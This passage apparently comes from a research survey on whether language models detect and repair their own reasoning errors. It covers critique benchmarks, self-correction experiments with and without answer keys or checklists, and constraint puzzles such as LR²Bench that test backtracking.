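Scoring the final answer rewards a model even more for solving the problem again. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this shortcut and designed the prompt to discourage it. Human reviewers found that 98 of 100 sampled critiques followed the required format. But a model can write a critique and a correction without using the critique to find the right answer. *Detection Is Not Enough* recommends also measuring, for any checker, how many flagged wrong answers the follow-up repairs and how many flagged right answers it damages.

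### Errors in long reasoning traces

The answers in CriticBench are mostly short. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 longer reasoning traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, averaging about 4,400 tokens each. The researchers divided each trace into sections, 16 on average, and people with postgraduate degrees marked the sections that contained errors. The tested model had to list all the faulty sections.

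GPT-4 Turbo did best, with an F1 score of 40.8. It found 57% of the faulty sections on average, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. Reasoning models had no advantage. DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.4 and o1-preview 27.0, both below GPT-4o mini, a small non-reasoning model that scored 37.8. Scores fell as traces grew longer. Most models recognised calculation errors more easily than strategy errors.

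The critique scores still measure how well a model checks finished text when asked. The human annotations are closer to measuring spontaneous reflection, because they also mark where the reasoning models reconsidered their own work and whether doing so helped. On average, 67.8% of these reflections did not lead to a correct answer. The proportion may be lower in ordinary use, because He and colleagues selected traces that were likely to contain errors.

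### Separating detection, location and repair

Li scored detection and repair separately when testing models on their own errors, which avoids treating a lucky repair as proof that the model noticed its mistake. Li did not score the models' guesses about where the errors were.

DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest of the three models, had the lowest repair rate without hints. Li proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, which a second look is less likely to reveal. The idea is plausible but weakly supported. With only 30 errors, DeepSeek-Chat's repair rate of 16.7% has a confidence interval from 6% to 35%, which includes both of the other models' rates.

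The models also classified their own errors, and Li did not check their labels against human judgements. DeepSeek-Chat labelled 44% of its errors as misinterpretation, 33% as faulty logic and 22% as calculation. Those percentages cannot come from 30 cases, though they would fit nine.

With up to three rounds of review, GPT-3.5 corrected 67.9% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 60.8%. Only wrong answers went through review, so the experiment could not measure how many right answers the same procedure would have made wrong.

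Error location is hard to score properly. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that a faulty step can look plausible until its consequences appear later. A checker that reads the trace in order may then name the later step instead of the original mistake.

### Whether models judge themselves less well

Several benchmarks suggest that models are worse at finding their own errors than other models' errors. In DeltaBench, DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on those of the other reasoning models. In *RiddleBench* (2025), QwQ-32B flagged 17.3% of its own flawed reasoning and 44.1% of another model's. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about sound recordings, found the same pattern in four of six models. The two exceptions were among the weaker critics.

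A weakness of these comparisons is that a model's own errors and another model's errors are different sets, and one set may be harder to spot. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step checking in advanced mathematics, both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 caught a smaller share of errors in Gemini's solutions than in any other model's. Those errors may have been hard for any reader to find, so Gemini's result may not reflect blindness to its own mistakes.

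Gemini seemed biased toward its own solutions when the steps were correct. It accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% in GPT-5's. To separate such a bias from how hard the errors are to find, researchers need several models to judge the same set of solutions, including some that each model wrote.

### Newer models as reviewers

Newer models are much more useful as reviewers. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra searched other models' failed traces for errors and proposed repairs without seeing the correct answers. A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, checked 48 of the error locations, confirmed 42, and approved the repairs at 33 of those 42. The check did not measure how many errors GPT-6 Astra missed, and because every trace had failed, it could not show whether GPT-6 Astra would wrongly find errors in correct traces.

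Models that are strong at solving problems still overlook errors when they review solutions. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on both writing and grading mathematical proofs. Reasoning errors made up 28% of its failures when writing proofs, but 66% of the errors it missed when grading them. The second figure depends partly on which errors the test proofs contained. Even so, a model that seldom makes a certain kind of mistake may not be good at noticing it.

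Omissions are especially hard for models to spot. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave altered reasoning about images to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models were worse at noticing a missing premise than a contradiction or an invented fact, and their verdicts on omissions changed between repeated runs. When prompted to look for omissions, they caught more but also raised more false alarms.

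A second review may add more if it comes from a different model than if the same model runs again. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their findings, compared with between 37% and 46% for reviews by different models.

All these tests instruct the reviewer to look for errors. *RPCBench* (2026) drops that instruction. It gave eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, requests for recommendations, each based on a flawed premise that the model had to detect unprompted. On average, the models detected about 52% of the flawed premises, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, detected 60%. After detecting a flaw, a model could usually locate it and respond sensibly. However, the flaws were in the users' requests, not in the models' own reasoning.

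## The same tasks with and without outside feedback

Critique benchmarks don't show how much of the gain in a feedback loop such as Reflexion comes from the model's own reflection and how much comes from the signal that an answer is wrong. Researchers can separate the two by running the same tasks with and without the outside feedback. Huang and colleagues did this in 2023 by removing the answer key from loops that had seemed to show models correcting themselves.

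### Removing the answer key

Huang and colleagues chose three sets of questions on which earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction: GSM8K, with 1,319 school word problems; CommonSenseQA, with 1,221 five-option questions about everyday knowledge; and the 100 HotpotQA questions from the Reflexion experiments, which the models now had to answer from memory. GPT-3.5 answered all of them. GPT-4 answered the HotpotQA questions and a sample of 200 from each of the two larger sets.

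The model first answered the question. It was then prompted to review its answer for problems, and prompted again to write a new answer using that review. It could go through up to two rounds of this. In the oracle condition, a program compared each answer with the answer key and ended the loop as soon as the answer was right. In the other condition, the model reviewed every answer and had to decide for itself whether to keep it.

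| Model and questions | First answer | With the answer key | One review without it | Two reviews without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5, GSM8K** | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| **GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA** | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| **GPT-3.5, HotpotQA** | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| **GPT-4, GSM8K** | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| **GPT-4, CommonSenseQA** | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
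| **GPT-4, HotpotQA** | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

Every score rose with the answer key, but after two reviews without it, every score was below its starting value. Some of the differences are small, since two points on a sample of 200 are only four questions, but they are consistent in direction. GPT-4-Turbo and the open model Llama 2 70B also lost accuracy without the key. On GSM8K, two reviews lowered GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy from 91.5% to 90.0% and Llama 2's from 62.0% to 36.5%.

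Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems, and its changes more often made a right answer wrong than the reverse. It changed its answers far more often on CommonSenseQA. The wrong options there tend to look relevant to the question, so a model checking its first answer for problems can easily switch to one of them.

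A model could correct its answer even when its review misidentified the error. One problem asked for the cost of gift bags at $2 each for 16 invited guests. It stated that the host needed 0.75 bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests would stay away. GPT-3.5 allowed for the absences twice and got 9 bags instead of 12. In its review, it wrongly rejected the 0.75 figure, but its new calculation gave 12 bags and the right price of $24.

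### Why a review can lower accuracy

The table makes more sense with a little arithmetic. Let A be the share of first answers that are right. The fix rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that the review makes right, and the break rate, b, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Then

accuracy after review = A(1 − b) + (1 − A)f

change in accuracy = (1 − A)f − Ab

A review therefore helps only if f / b is greater than A / (1 − A). This threshold rises with accuracy because a stronger model has more right answers to break and fewer wrong ones to fix. For a model that gets half its answers right, the fix rate only has to exceed the break rate. At 75% accuracy, it must be more than three times as high, and at 90%, more than nine times. GPT-4 started at 95.5% on GSM8K, where the ratio is 21. Even if it had fixed every mistake, it would have lost accuracy overall by breaking more than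 4.7% of its right answers.

An answer key sets b to zero, because right answers never go back for review. The change is then (1 − A)f, which cannot be negative. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) therefore treats the score with the key as an upper limit in its tests of small models, so a model that cannot improve with the key should not improve without it. A model that improves with the key may still get worse without it. GPT-3.5 gained 13.9 points on CommonSenseQA with the key and lost 37.7 in one review without it. To lose that much, it must have changed nearly half of its right answers to wrong ones, or more if it also corrected some wrong ones.

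### What guessing achieves with an answer key

On multiple-choice questions the key also gives away part of the answer. Each time the loop continues, it has ruled out one more option. Suppose that a model has no idea which answer is right and just picks another option whenever the loop continues, never the same one twice. Its first new guess is right with a probability of 1/4. If that fails, three options remain, and the second guess is right with a probability of 1/3. The chance of success within two guesses is

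1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2

GPT-3.5 had answered 24.2% of the questions wrongly, so two blind guesses at each would have raised its accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. It reached 89.7%, slightly better than guessing, but guessing alone would have achieved most of the gain. By the same calculation, guessing would have raised GPT-4's accuracy from 82% to 91%, but it reached only 85.5%, perhaps because it often kept an answer that the answer key had already ruled out.

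Without the answer key, the same guessing lowers accuracy. In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) calculate the effect of a model changing a random share h of its answers to a different option out of k. If its starting accuracy is A, it loses hA and gains back h(1 − A)/(k − 1). With five options and a starting accuracy of 75.8%, the net loss is about 0.7h. Random changes to 54% of the answers would be enough to produce GPT-3.5's fall to 38.1%.

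GSM8K is a better test because its answers are numbers, and a blind guess is almost never right. GPT-3.5 corrected about 35% of its wrong answers on GSM8K with the key. But the model's sampling setting made its output vary between attempts, so it might have solved some of those problems on a plain second attempt. The experiment didn't test plain second attempts, so it cannot show what the written reviews added.

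### Better first prompts and equal computation

Huang and colleagues also examined whether a weak first prompt can make self-correction appear to work. In Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a model criticises and rewrites its own output. One of its tests required a text that used all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not make clear that all were required. The model then had to look for missing concepts in the feedback stage. When Huang and colleagues reran the test with GPT-3.5, self-correction raised the share of concepts in the text from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full requirement into the first prompt, a single call covered 81.8% of the concepts, and adding the self-correction procedure, at seven calls, lowered this to 75.1%.

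None of the three review prompts tried on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 raised accuracy above that of the first answer on either GSM8K or CommonSenseQA, but the wording did affect the size of the loss. GPT-4-Turbo lost 3.5 points on GSM8K after one review with the default prompt, which told it to report any serious problems. It lost half a point when the prompt told it to verify its answer and explain.

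The other control was a compute-matched baseline, which may use as many calls or tokens as the method under test. The researchers used one to test multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debated the GSM8K problems for two rounds, producing nine answers per problem, and reached 83.0% accuracy. A vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

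A single answer scored 76.7%, so comparing the debate only with that score would have credited the copies' criticism with a gain of more than six points. Huang and colleagues argue that the debate is better understood as a kind of vote.

### Neutral wording and zero temperature

Liu and colleagues reply that models have some ability to correct themselves, and that Huang and colleagues' conditions hid it. They object first to the wording of the prompt, because an instruction to "find problems" implies that there are some. Their own neutral prompt asks the model to verify whether the response is the most appropriate answer and to justify its verdict, and it avoids even the words "correct" and "incorrect". They also object that Huang and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each next token, and at zero it always picks the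 most probable one.

With the neutral prompt at zero temperature, accuracy rose in nearly every combination of four models and six sets of questions. The gains were small, with the four models' averages rising by 0.6 to 1.1 points. The paper's counts for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA show the source of the improvement over Huang and colleagues' prompt.

| Wording of the review prompt | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed | Net change |
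|---|---|---|---|
| **"Find problems"** | 149 of 927 (16.1%) | 32 of 294 (10.9%) | −117 |
| **Asks whether the answer is correct** | 57 of 927 (6.1%) | 16 of 294 (5.4%) | −41 |
| **Neutral** | 11 of 927 (1.2%) | 12 of 294 (4.1%) | +1 |

At this level of accuracy, the fix rate must be at least 3.2 times the break rate for a review to raise accuracy. With the neutral prompt the ratio was 3.4, which yielded one extra right answer in 1,221. The neutral prompt mostly led GPT-3.5 to leave its answers alone. It did not make the model better at finding its mistakes, since the model fixed fewer than with "find problems". On GSM8K, where GPT-3.5 seldom changed a right answer to a wrong one with any wording, the supposedly biased prompt gained eight right answers and the neutral one gained four.

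A slight change in sampling temperature raised GPT-4's accuracy more than self-correction did. On the first 200 CommonSenseQA questions, self-correction fixed seven answers and broke none, which raised accuracy from 81.0% to 84.5%. At a temperature of 0.3 or 0.5, GPT-4 got 86.5% of the same questions right on its first attempt.

The effect of temperature depended on the model. Liu and colleagues kept the first answers fixed and raised only the temperature of the review, from 0 to 1. At 0, the review left GPT-3.5's score unchanged, but at 1 it lowered the score by 2.4 points. GPT-4 still gained 3.5 points at 1. They noticed that GPT-3.5 tended to state its verdict before justifying it, whereas GPT-4 gave its reasons first. When the verdict comes first, it depends on one uncertain choice of token, and the explanation then has to agree with it. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' experiment,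 GPT-4's opening "yes" or "no" committed it to a false factorisation.

Neither objection refutes the original finding. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 at zero temperature, with a default prompt that said the answer "could be either correct or incorrect", and both models still lost accuracy. Another of Liu and colleagues' results supports the concern about weak first prompts. When they did not ask GPT-3.5 for reasoning in its first answer, having it review that answer and give reasons before its verdict raised accuracy from 75.35% to 75.92%. GPT-3.5 reached the same 75.92% without a review when they asked for reasoning in the first answer.

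### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

If reviews fail because of poor judgement, they should work better where a model can check an answer reliably. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, by Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, tests this with newer models on several kinds of task. The clearest case is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem lists clauses such as "x₁ or not x₅", and the solver has to set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. Finding such values can take a long search, but checking them takes a single pass through the clauses.

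All five models improved on the 234 SAT problems. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%. Haiku corrected about 74% of its wrong answers and did not make any right answer wrong. Its own check of the clauses thus had the same effect as the answer key in Huang and colleagues' experiment, but used only the information in the problem.

Results on other tasks were mixed. On the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, two models gained between 4 and 6 points, Gemini 3 Pro gained one, and Haiku and Mistral Large lost slightly. Haiku started at 35.0%, so it had more wrong answers than right ones and could avoid a loss with a fix rate just over half its break rate. But it broke 38% of its right answers and fixed 20% of its wrong ones, so it ended half a point lower. In the word game Codenames, Haiku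 had to give a one-word clue that points to some words on a board and away from others. On review it replaced 98.7% of its clues, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

A gain from a very low starting point can also be misleading. Mistral Large's score rose from 9.5% to 12.5% on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, even though it changed 63% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Random guessing would score 20% on questions with five options, so a model that starts below 10% could gain by changing its answers at random.

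Stav and colleagues then compared the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated each task on how easy its answers were to check and how much reasoning it required. Gains from self-correction tended to rise with both ratings, with rank correlations of 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning. Film recommendations, which rated low on both, lost 4.3 points on average. But the ratings only loosely predicted the gains. Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives where from a list of clues, gained the most at 16.2 points but rated below average for ease of checking.

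The study has no compute-matched baseline. Reviewing a SAT answer adds one model call, and critiquing and revising a BIG-Bench Extra Hard answer adds two. Stav and colleagues say they did not examine sampling or majority voting, so the gains may come partly from making another attempt. For SAT, the natural comparison would be two independent attempts, with the model keeping whichever one satisfies the formula.

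The prompts also differ in ways that favour the revision, although the researchers checked them for hidden hints and extra requirements. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the first prompt describes the model as a "precise short-answer engine" or its multiple-choice equivalent, while the revision prompt allows it to think step by step. On SAT, only the review prompt includes an instruction to go through the clauses one by one. Haiku's 18-point gain is too large to dismiss, and it did not change any right answers to wrong ones, which is consistent with it actually checking its work. It is not known how much a fuller first prompt would have improved the first answers.

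### With and without a list of what is missing

Most of these questions have one right answer. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to essays, legal problems and other open-ended work. It has 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including questions from the California bar exam and from the entrance essays of South Korean universities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 grades it as meeting all of them.

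The researchers ran 34 models on the same problems in two conditions, each lasting up to five turns. In the first condition, the model receives no feedback and decides at each turn whether to keep refining its answer. In the second, each new prompt lists the criteria that the previous answer failed to meet.

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn without feedback | Fifth turn with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
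| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| **GPT-5** | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| **Claude Opus 4.1** | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B Instruct** | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Without feedback, no model gained more than 2.6 points, and many got worse. With feedback, most large models passed more than half of the problems by the second turn. The smallest models improved much less, so using feedback is also an ability that some models lack.

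This experiment uses oracle feedback, which comes directly from the marking scheme. For most problems, language models drafted the checklist from a reference answer and the researchers then revised it, so a criterion can reveal part of the right answer. Claude Opus 4.1's score of 98.4% shows that it can follow a list of corrections.

To separate the effect of knowing the criteria from that of knowing which ones an answer had missed, Lee and colleagues gave two models the complete checklist for each problem without marking the failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reached 75.8% by the fifth turn, compared with 31.3% without the criteria and 94.7% when it was told which ones it had failed. By that measure, knowing the criteria added 44.5 points, and knowing which ones the answer had failed added another 18.9. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that models can refine an answer but struggle to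 identify what needs fixing. However, some of the 44.5 points may have little to do with finding errors. Huang and colleagues' point about first prompts applies again, because a model that had seen the checklist before it started would presumably have written a better first answer.

When the researchers supplied only half of the criteria, models fixed the points on the list and made little progress on the others. Models generally failed to improve without feedback, but on the legal problems Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. Lee and colleagues say that different prompts or a higher limit on output length might change the results.

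An instruction can also state a criterion without pointing to a mistake. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, tested small models on questions that invite stereotyped answers but don't give the information needed to answer them. On questions about age, Mistral-7B gave the unbiased response, that the answer is unknown, 58.6% of the time. An instruction not to rely on stereotypes raised this to 87.0%, and adding comments from another model raised it to 98.8%. With the instruction and step-by-step reasoning but no outside comments, the rate was 99.3%, so the model did not need the comments to do this well.

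Those improvements did not depend on recognising a fault. In a separate test on toxic language, Liu, Qi and colleagues showed models two of their own responses from the same series of revisions and asked which was less toxic. Mistral-7B chose correctly less often than its revisions had reduced the toxicity, which suggests that a model can improve text when instructed to without being able to tell which version is better.

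### Whether a second attempt repeats the same mistake

A higher score after reflection may mean that a model understood its mistake, or only that it tried again. To tell these apart, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, looked at the attempts that failed twice. They asked eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, to write items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made of short trick questions. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

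Each new item needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it could not be copied from the published tests. The models either invented their items or looked for existing trick questions that were suitable. Three language models graded each item, and it failed if any of them objected. The model that wrote a failed item then had to explain the failure, write advice for itself, and try again with that advice in its prompt.

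The share of valid items rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. As with an answer key, the share could not fall, because the models replaced only the items that the graders had rejected. Weatherhead and colleagues also included a plain retry, in which they told the model to replace the failed items but gave it no advice. This worked as well as two of the three kinds of written reflection. The third kind, in which the model used its own explanation of the failure, did better overall, but the difference was not significant in six of the eight models taken separately.

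Of 567 retries that failed again, 484 (85.4%) failed in the same way as before. A few kinds of failure were so common that many of these repeats would have occurred by chance. The researchers estimated the chance level at 74.7%, about 11 points below the observed rate. If the models had understood what was wrong, the repeat rate should have fallen below chance, because the remaining failures would have been of other kinds.

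One trace from o4-mini shows how this can happen. The model considered a well-known riddle about lily pads that double in area every day. Its reasoning included the rule against copying from the Cognitive Reflection Test but wrongly stated that the riddle was not part of the test, and it submitted the riddle. On the second attempt, it submitted the riddle again with the same justification. The model took the rule into account both times, but the second attempt did not correct the false belief that caused the mistake.

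The grading is a weak point because human judgements agreed only moderately with those of the three models. Some of the "failures" may therefore have been sound items with no fault to correct. The models also never had to find the bad items themselves, so the study tests what reflection adds after an outside signal, as Reflexion's comparison of reflection with plain retries did.

### What starts the review

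The best of these comparisons keep the model, the questions and the instruction to review the same and change only the outside information, so the difference in scores measures how much that information helps. Huang and colleagues' experiment tests the answer key this way, and RefineBench tests a list of missed criteria. The design cannot show whether a model would have looked for a mistake without being asked, because a prompt starts the review in both conditions. Haiku's strong record on SAT problems and GPT-3.5's sharp drop on CommonSenseQA are both results about prompted self-review.

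A reasoning model's first answer already reflects any checks in its trace, so a later review can correct only the errors that remain. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes its tests of such models as measuring "additional explicit revision after their existing deliberation". A small gain from the review may mean that the model checks its work badly, or that it has already done most of the checking it can do. Stav and colleagues suggest the second explanation for Gemini's modest gains.

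In RefineBench, DeepSeek-R1 often used words that signal self-correction while working on its first answers, but used them much less from the second turn on, when the prompt asked it to refine what it had written. Its reasoning traces also became about 70% shorter. On a probability problem about balls in boxes, it first interrupted itself with "Wait, actually" and tried several approaches, but by the third turn it was mainly confirming that its earlier solution was complete. Between the second and third turns, it stopped meeting about 43% of the checklist items it had met and fixed about 14% of those it had missed. Lee and colleagues' keyword counts are a crude measure, but they suggest that R1 did most of its reconsidering before anyone asked for it.

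## Puzzles that call for guessing, checking and backtracking

Testing whether a model reconsiders its work unasked requires tasks in which it can find its mistakes without feedback or a second prompt. Chen and colleagues built LR²Bench for this purpose. They argue that earlier studies, including Reflexion, CRITIC and Lin and colleagues' CriticBench, mainly measured how models respond to feedback. They write that reflection also includes exploring possible solutions, adjusting a strategy and adapting after a contradiction.

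LR²Bench consists of constraint satisfaction problems, in which the solver must assign values to a set of variables without breaking any stated rule. In Sudoku, the variables are the empty cells, and the rules forbid a digit from appearing twice in any row, column or box. A wrong guess eventually leads to a contradiction, such as a cell that no digit fits. The solver can notice the contradiction without outside help, because the question contains the rules. It then has to backtrack, which means going back to the guess and abandoning it.

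### Six kinds of puzzle and four scores

Chen and colleagues collected 850 puzzles by hand, mostly from newspapers and puzzle websites.

| Puzzle | What the solver has to do | Number |
|---|---|---|
| **Crossword** | Fill a grid with words that fit the clues and share letters where they cross | 150 |
| **Acrostic** | Answer clues whose letters also spell out a hidden quotation | 100 |
| **Logic puzzle** | Match people to dates, vehicles and so on from a list of clues | 200 |
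| **Cryptogram** | Decode a quotation in which each letter stands for another | 100 |
| **Sudoku** | Complete a 4×4 or 9×9 grid | 200 |
| **Drop quote** | Put the letters listed for each column into the right rows to form a quotation | 100 |

The model receives the rules, two solved examples and the puzzle, and has one attempt. Each puzzle breaks down into N smaller answers, such as the words of a crossword or the cells of a Sudoku. If gᵢ is the correct answer to part i and pᵢ is the model's answer, the four scores for a puzzle are

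completion ratio = (1/N) × Σ [pᵢ is not empty]

subtask accuracy = (1/N) × Σ [pᵢ = gᵢ]

exact match = 1 if subtask accuracy is 1, and 0 otherwise

partial match = 1 if subtask accuracy is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise

Each square bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a crossword has ten clues, and a model answers nine of them, seven correctly. Its completion ratio is 0.9 and its subtask accuracy is 0.7. It scores 1 on partial match and 0 on exact match.

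### The first results

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models. These exact-match scores date from early 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest.

| Puzzle | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crossword** | 24.7% | 16.7% | 1.3% |
| **Acrostic** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Logic puzzle** | 41.0% | 42.5% | 3.5% |
| **Cryptogram** | 13.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| **Sudoku** | 50.0% | 50.0% | 14.5% |
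| **Drop quote** | 13.0% | 7.0% | 0% |
| **Average of the six** | 23.6% | 20.0% | 3.2% |

The gap between the reasoning model o1-preview and the conventional model GPT-4o was widest on logic puzzles, at 37.5 points. Chen and colleagues attribute such gaps to the reasoning models' ability to check several constraints and backtrack. Both models did worse on larger puzzles. With four categories to match, o1-preview solved 92% of the logic puzzles, but with seven it solved 10%. GPT-4o solved 14% of the smallest puzzles and none of the others.

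On Sudoku, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 each averaged 50% because the 4×4 grids were too easy for them and the 9×9 grids were too hard. Both models solved every 4×4 grid, and no model solved any 9×9 grid.

In one of the failures the paper shows, GPT-4o was solving a logic puzzle and correctly restated a clue which implied that the owner of the 10-speed bike had an anniversary on 28 January or 23 November. It then gave that bike to Kayla, whose anniversary it placed on 6 March. Checking the answer against the clues once would have exposed the mistake.

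Other models identified a contradiction but could not resolve it. Llama 3.1 70B ruled out every remaining finishing time for a runner called Cassidy, so one of its earlier conclusions had to be wrong. The model repeated the same eliminations instead of going back to find the error. Chen and colleagues found that models with more repetition in their responses tended to complete fewer puzzles.

On cryptograms, the reasoning models often gave up. Chen and colleagues read 50 responses from DeepSeek-R1 and found that 39 settled for a best guess. Of 50 responses from QwQ-32B, 26 gave up with a partial answer and another 15 hit the length limit. One of R1's puzzles decodes to a 17-word remark by Baudelaire, complaining that people have forgotten the right to contradict oneself. R1 submitted an eight-word sentence about beauty and truth instead. Its stated reason for guessing was "the time I've spent",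 although the prompt set no time limit. Exact match gives zero to both this answer and GPT-4o's answer to the logic puzzle, even though R1's trace described its answer as a guess and GPT-4o's response showed no sign of doubt.

### Newer models on similar puzzles

The LR²Bench leaderboard lists only the 16 models from the paper, so evidence about later models has to come from other puzzle tests. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 21 kinds of puzzle at four levels of difficulty. On several, including the number puzzle Keen and the domino puzzle Dominosa, GPT-5 solved all five puzzles at each of the three lower levels and none at the hardest. In Solo, a form of Sudoku, it solved four of the five puzzles at the hardest level but none of the five at the "easy" level, where it wrote only about 800 tokens per puzzle. Since it could solve the hard Solo puzzles,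 an inability to backtrack probably does not explain its failures on the easy ones.

*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models on 300 puzzles of 20 kinds. A program can check every intermediate state of the board and name the rule that a move has broken. The model either answers in a single attempt or works over many turns while the program checks its progress. The best result was 56.0%, by GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort, according to the test's announcement, *Pencil Puzzle Benchmark* (Approximate Labs, 2026). GPT-5.2 worked over many turns with the program's feedback, so the figure measures feedback-driven correction at least as much as spontaneous reflection.

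### One Sudoku, with and without backtracking

LR²Bench assumes that its puzzles require reflection, so it infers reflection from correct answers. The paper's example of reflection, a 4×4 Sudoku, shows the problem with this assumption.

| | Puzzle | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | _ 3 _ 1 | 4 3 2 1 |
| **Row 2** | _ _ 4 _ | 2 1 4 3 |
| **Row 3** | _ 2 _ _ | 1 2 3 4 |
| **Row 4** | 3 _ 1 _ | 3 4 1 2 |

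In the printed excerpt, QwQ-32B-Preview lists 2 and 4 as options for the top left cell and tries 2. That leaves 4 for the third cell of row 1, but the third column already has a 4 in row 2. Without being told that the 2 was wrong, the model writes that its assumption was incorrect, goes back and changes the first cell to 4.

A solver can also complete the grid without guessing:

1. The third cell of row 1 cannot be 1 or 3, which are already in its row, or 4, which is already in its column. It must be 2, which leaves 4 for the first cell.
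2. In row 2, the second cell cannot be 4, which is in its row, or 2 or 3, which are in its column. It must be 1. The first cell cannot be 3 because column 1 already has one, so it is 2, and the last cell is 3.
3. In row 3, the first column already contains 2, 3 and 4, so the first cell is 1. The third column has a 4, so the third cell is 3 and the last is 4.
4. Row 4 lacks 2 and 4. The second column already has a 2, so the second cell is 4 and the last is 2.

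Every cell has only one possible value when the solver reaches it. Both routes use the fact that column 3 already contains a 4, and both produce the same grid. LR²Bench scores only that grid, so a model that backtracked would get the same score as one that never had to.

The logic puzzle that GPT-4o got wrong does not require guessing either. It asks which of four commuters is related to which actor, what each of them rides and when their anniversaries fall. According to the clues, Liam Neeson's cousin rides the mountain bike, and Morgan Freeman's cousin rides neither the segway nor the 10-speed bike, which leaves the skateboard. Robert Duvall's cousin has a later anniversary than the segway rider, so the segway rider must be Tom Cruise's cousin. The rest follows in the same way. QwQ-32B visibly backtracked instead. It tried one assumption, found a contradiction, tried another, found a second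 contradiction, and ended with a wrong guess, although deduction would have solved the puzzle.

Models can also learn to solve search problems without writing out a search. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) compared a model trained on the records of a backtracking program with one trained only on solutions. In one experiment, the solutions-only model solved most problems within ten independent attempts, while the backtracking model usually explored far more wrong paths before it found the answer. The comparison favours the solutions-only model in one respect, because something still has to pick the correct attempt out of the ten.

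### Prompts that ask for backtracking

A model that backtracks on LR²Bench may be following instructions. The Sudoku prompt includes a note that backtracking may be needed, with directions for trying a number and returning to an earlier decision if it causes a contradiction. The cryptogram prompt has instructions to try another assumption if one fails and to check the decoded message at the end. In the crossword and acrostic prompts, the solver is instructed to double-check each word against its clue.

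These are standing instructions, so the checks they prompt are not fully spontaneous. The prompts for logic puzzles and drop quotes contain no such advice, so those two types provide the best evidence of unprompted checking. All six prompts also ask the model to avoid "redundant and repeating content", which may discourage it from rechecking its work, at least in the part of the response the user sees.

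Chen and colleagues could measure the effect of these instructions by rerunning the same models without them. If the Sudoku scores stayed the same, the models would presumably have backtracked anyway.

### Knowledge, length and training

The models in the comparison differ in general knowledge as well as in their tendency to reflect. Crosswords and acrostics depend heavily on general knowledge, and GPT-4o answered 66.0% of crossword clues correctly, compared with 45.5% for the reasoning model o1-mini. Checking crossing letters helps little if a model cannot produce the right word. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that these puzzles require both knowledge and reflection.

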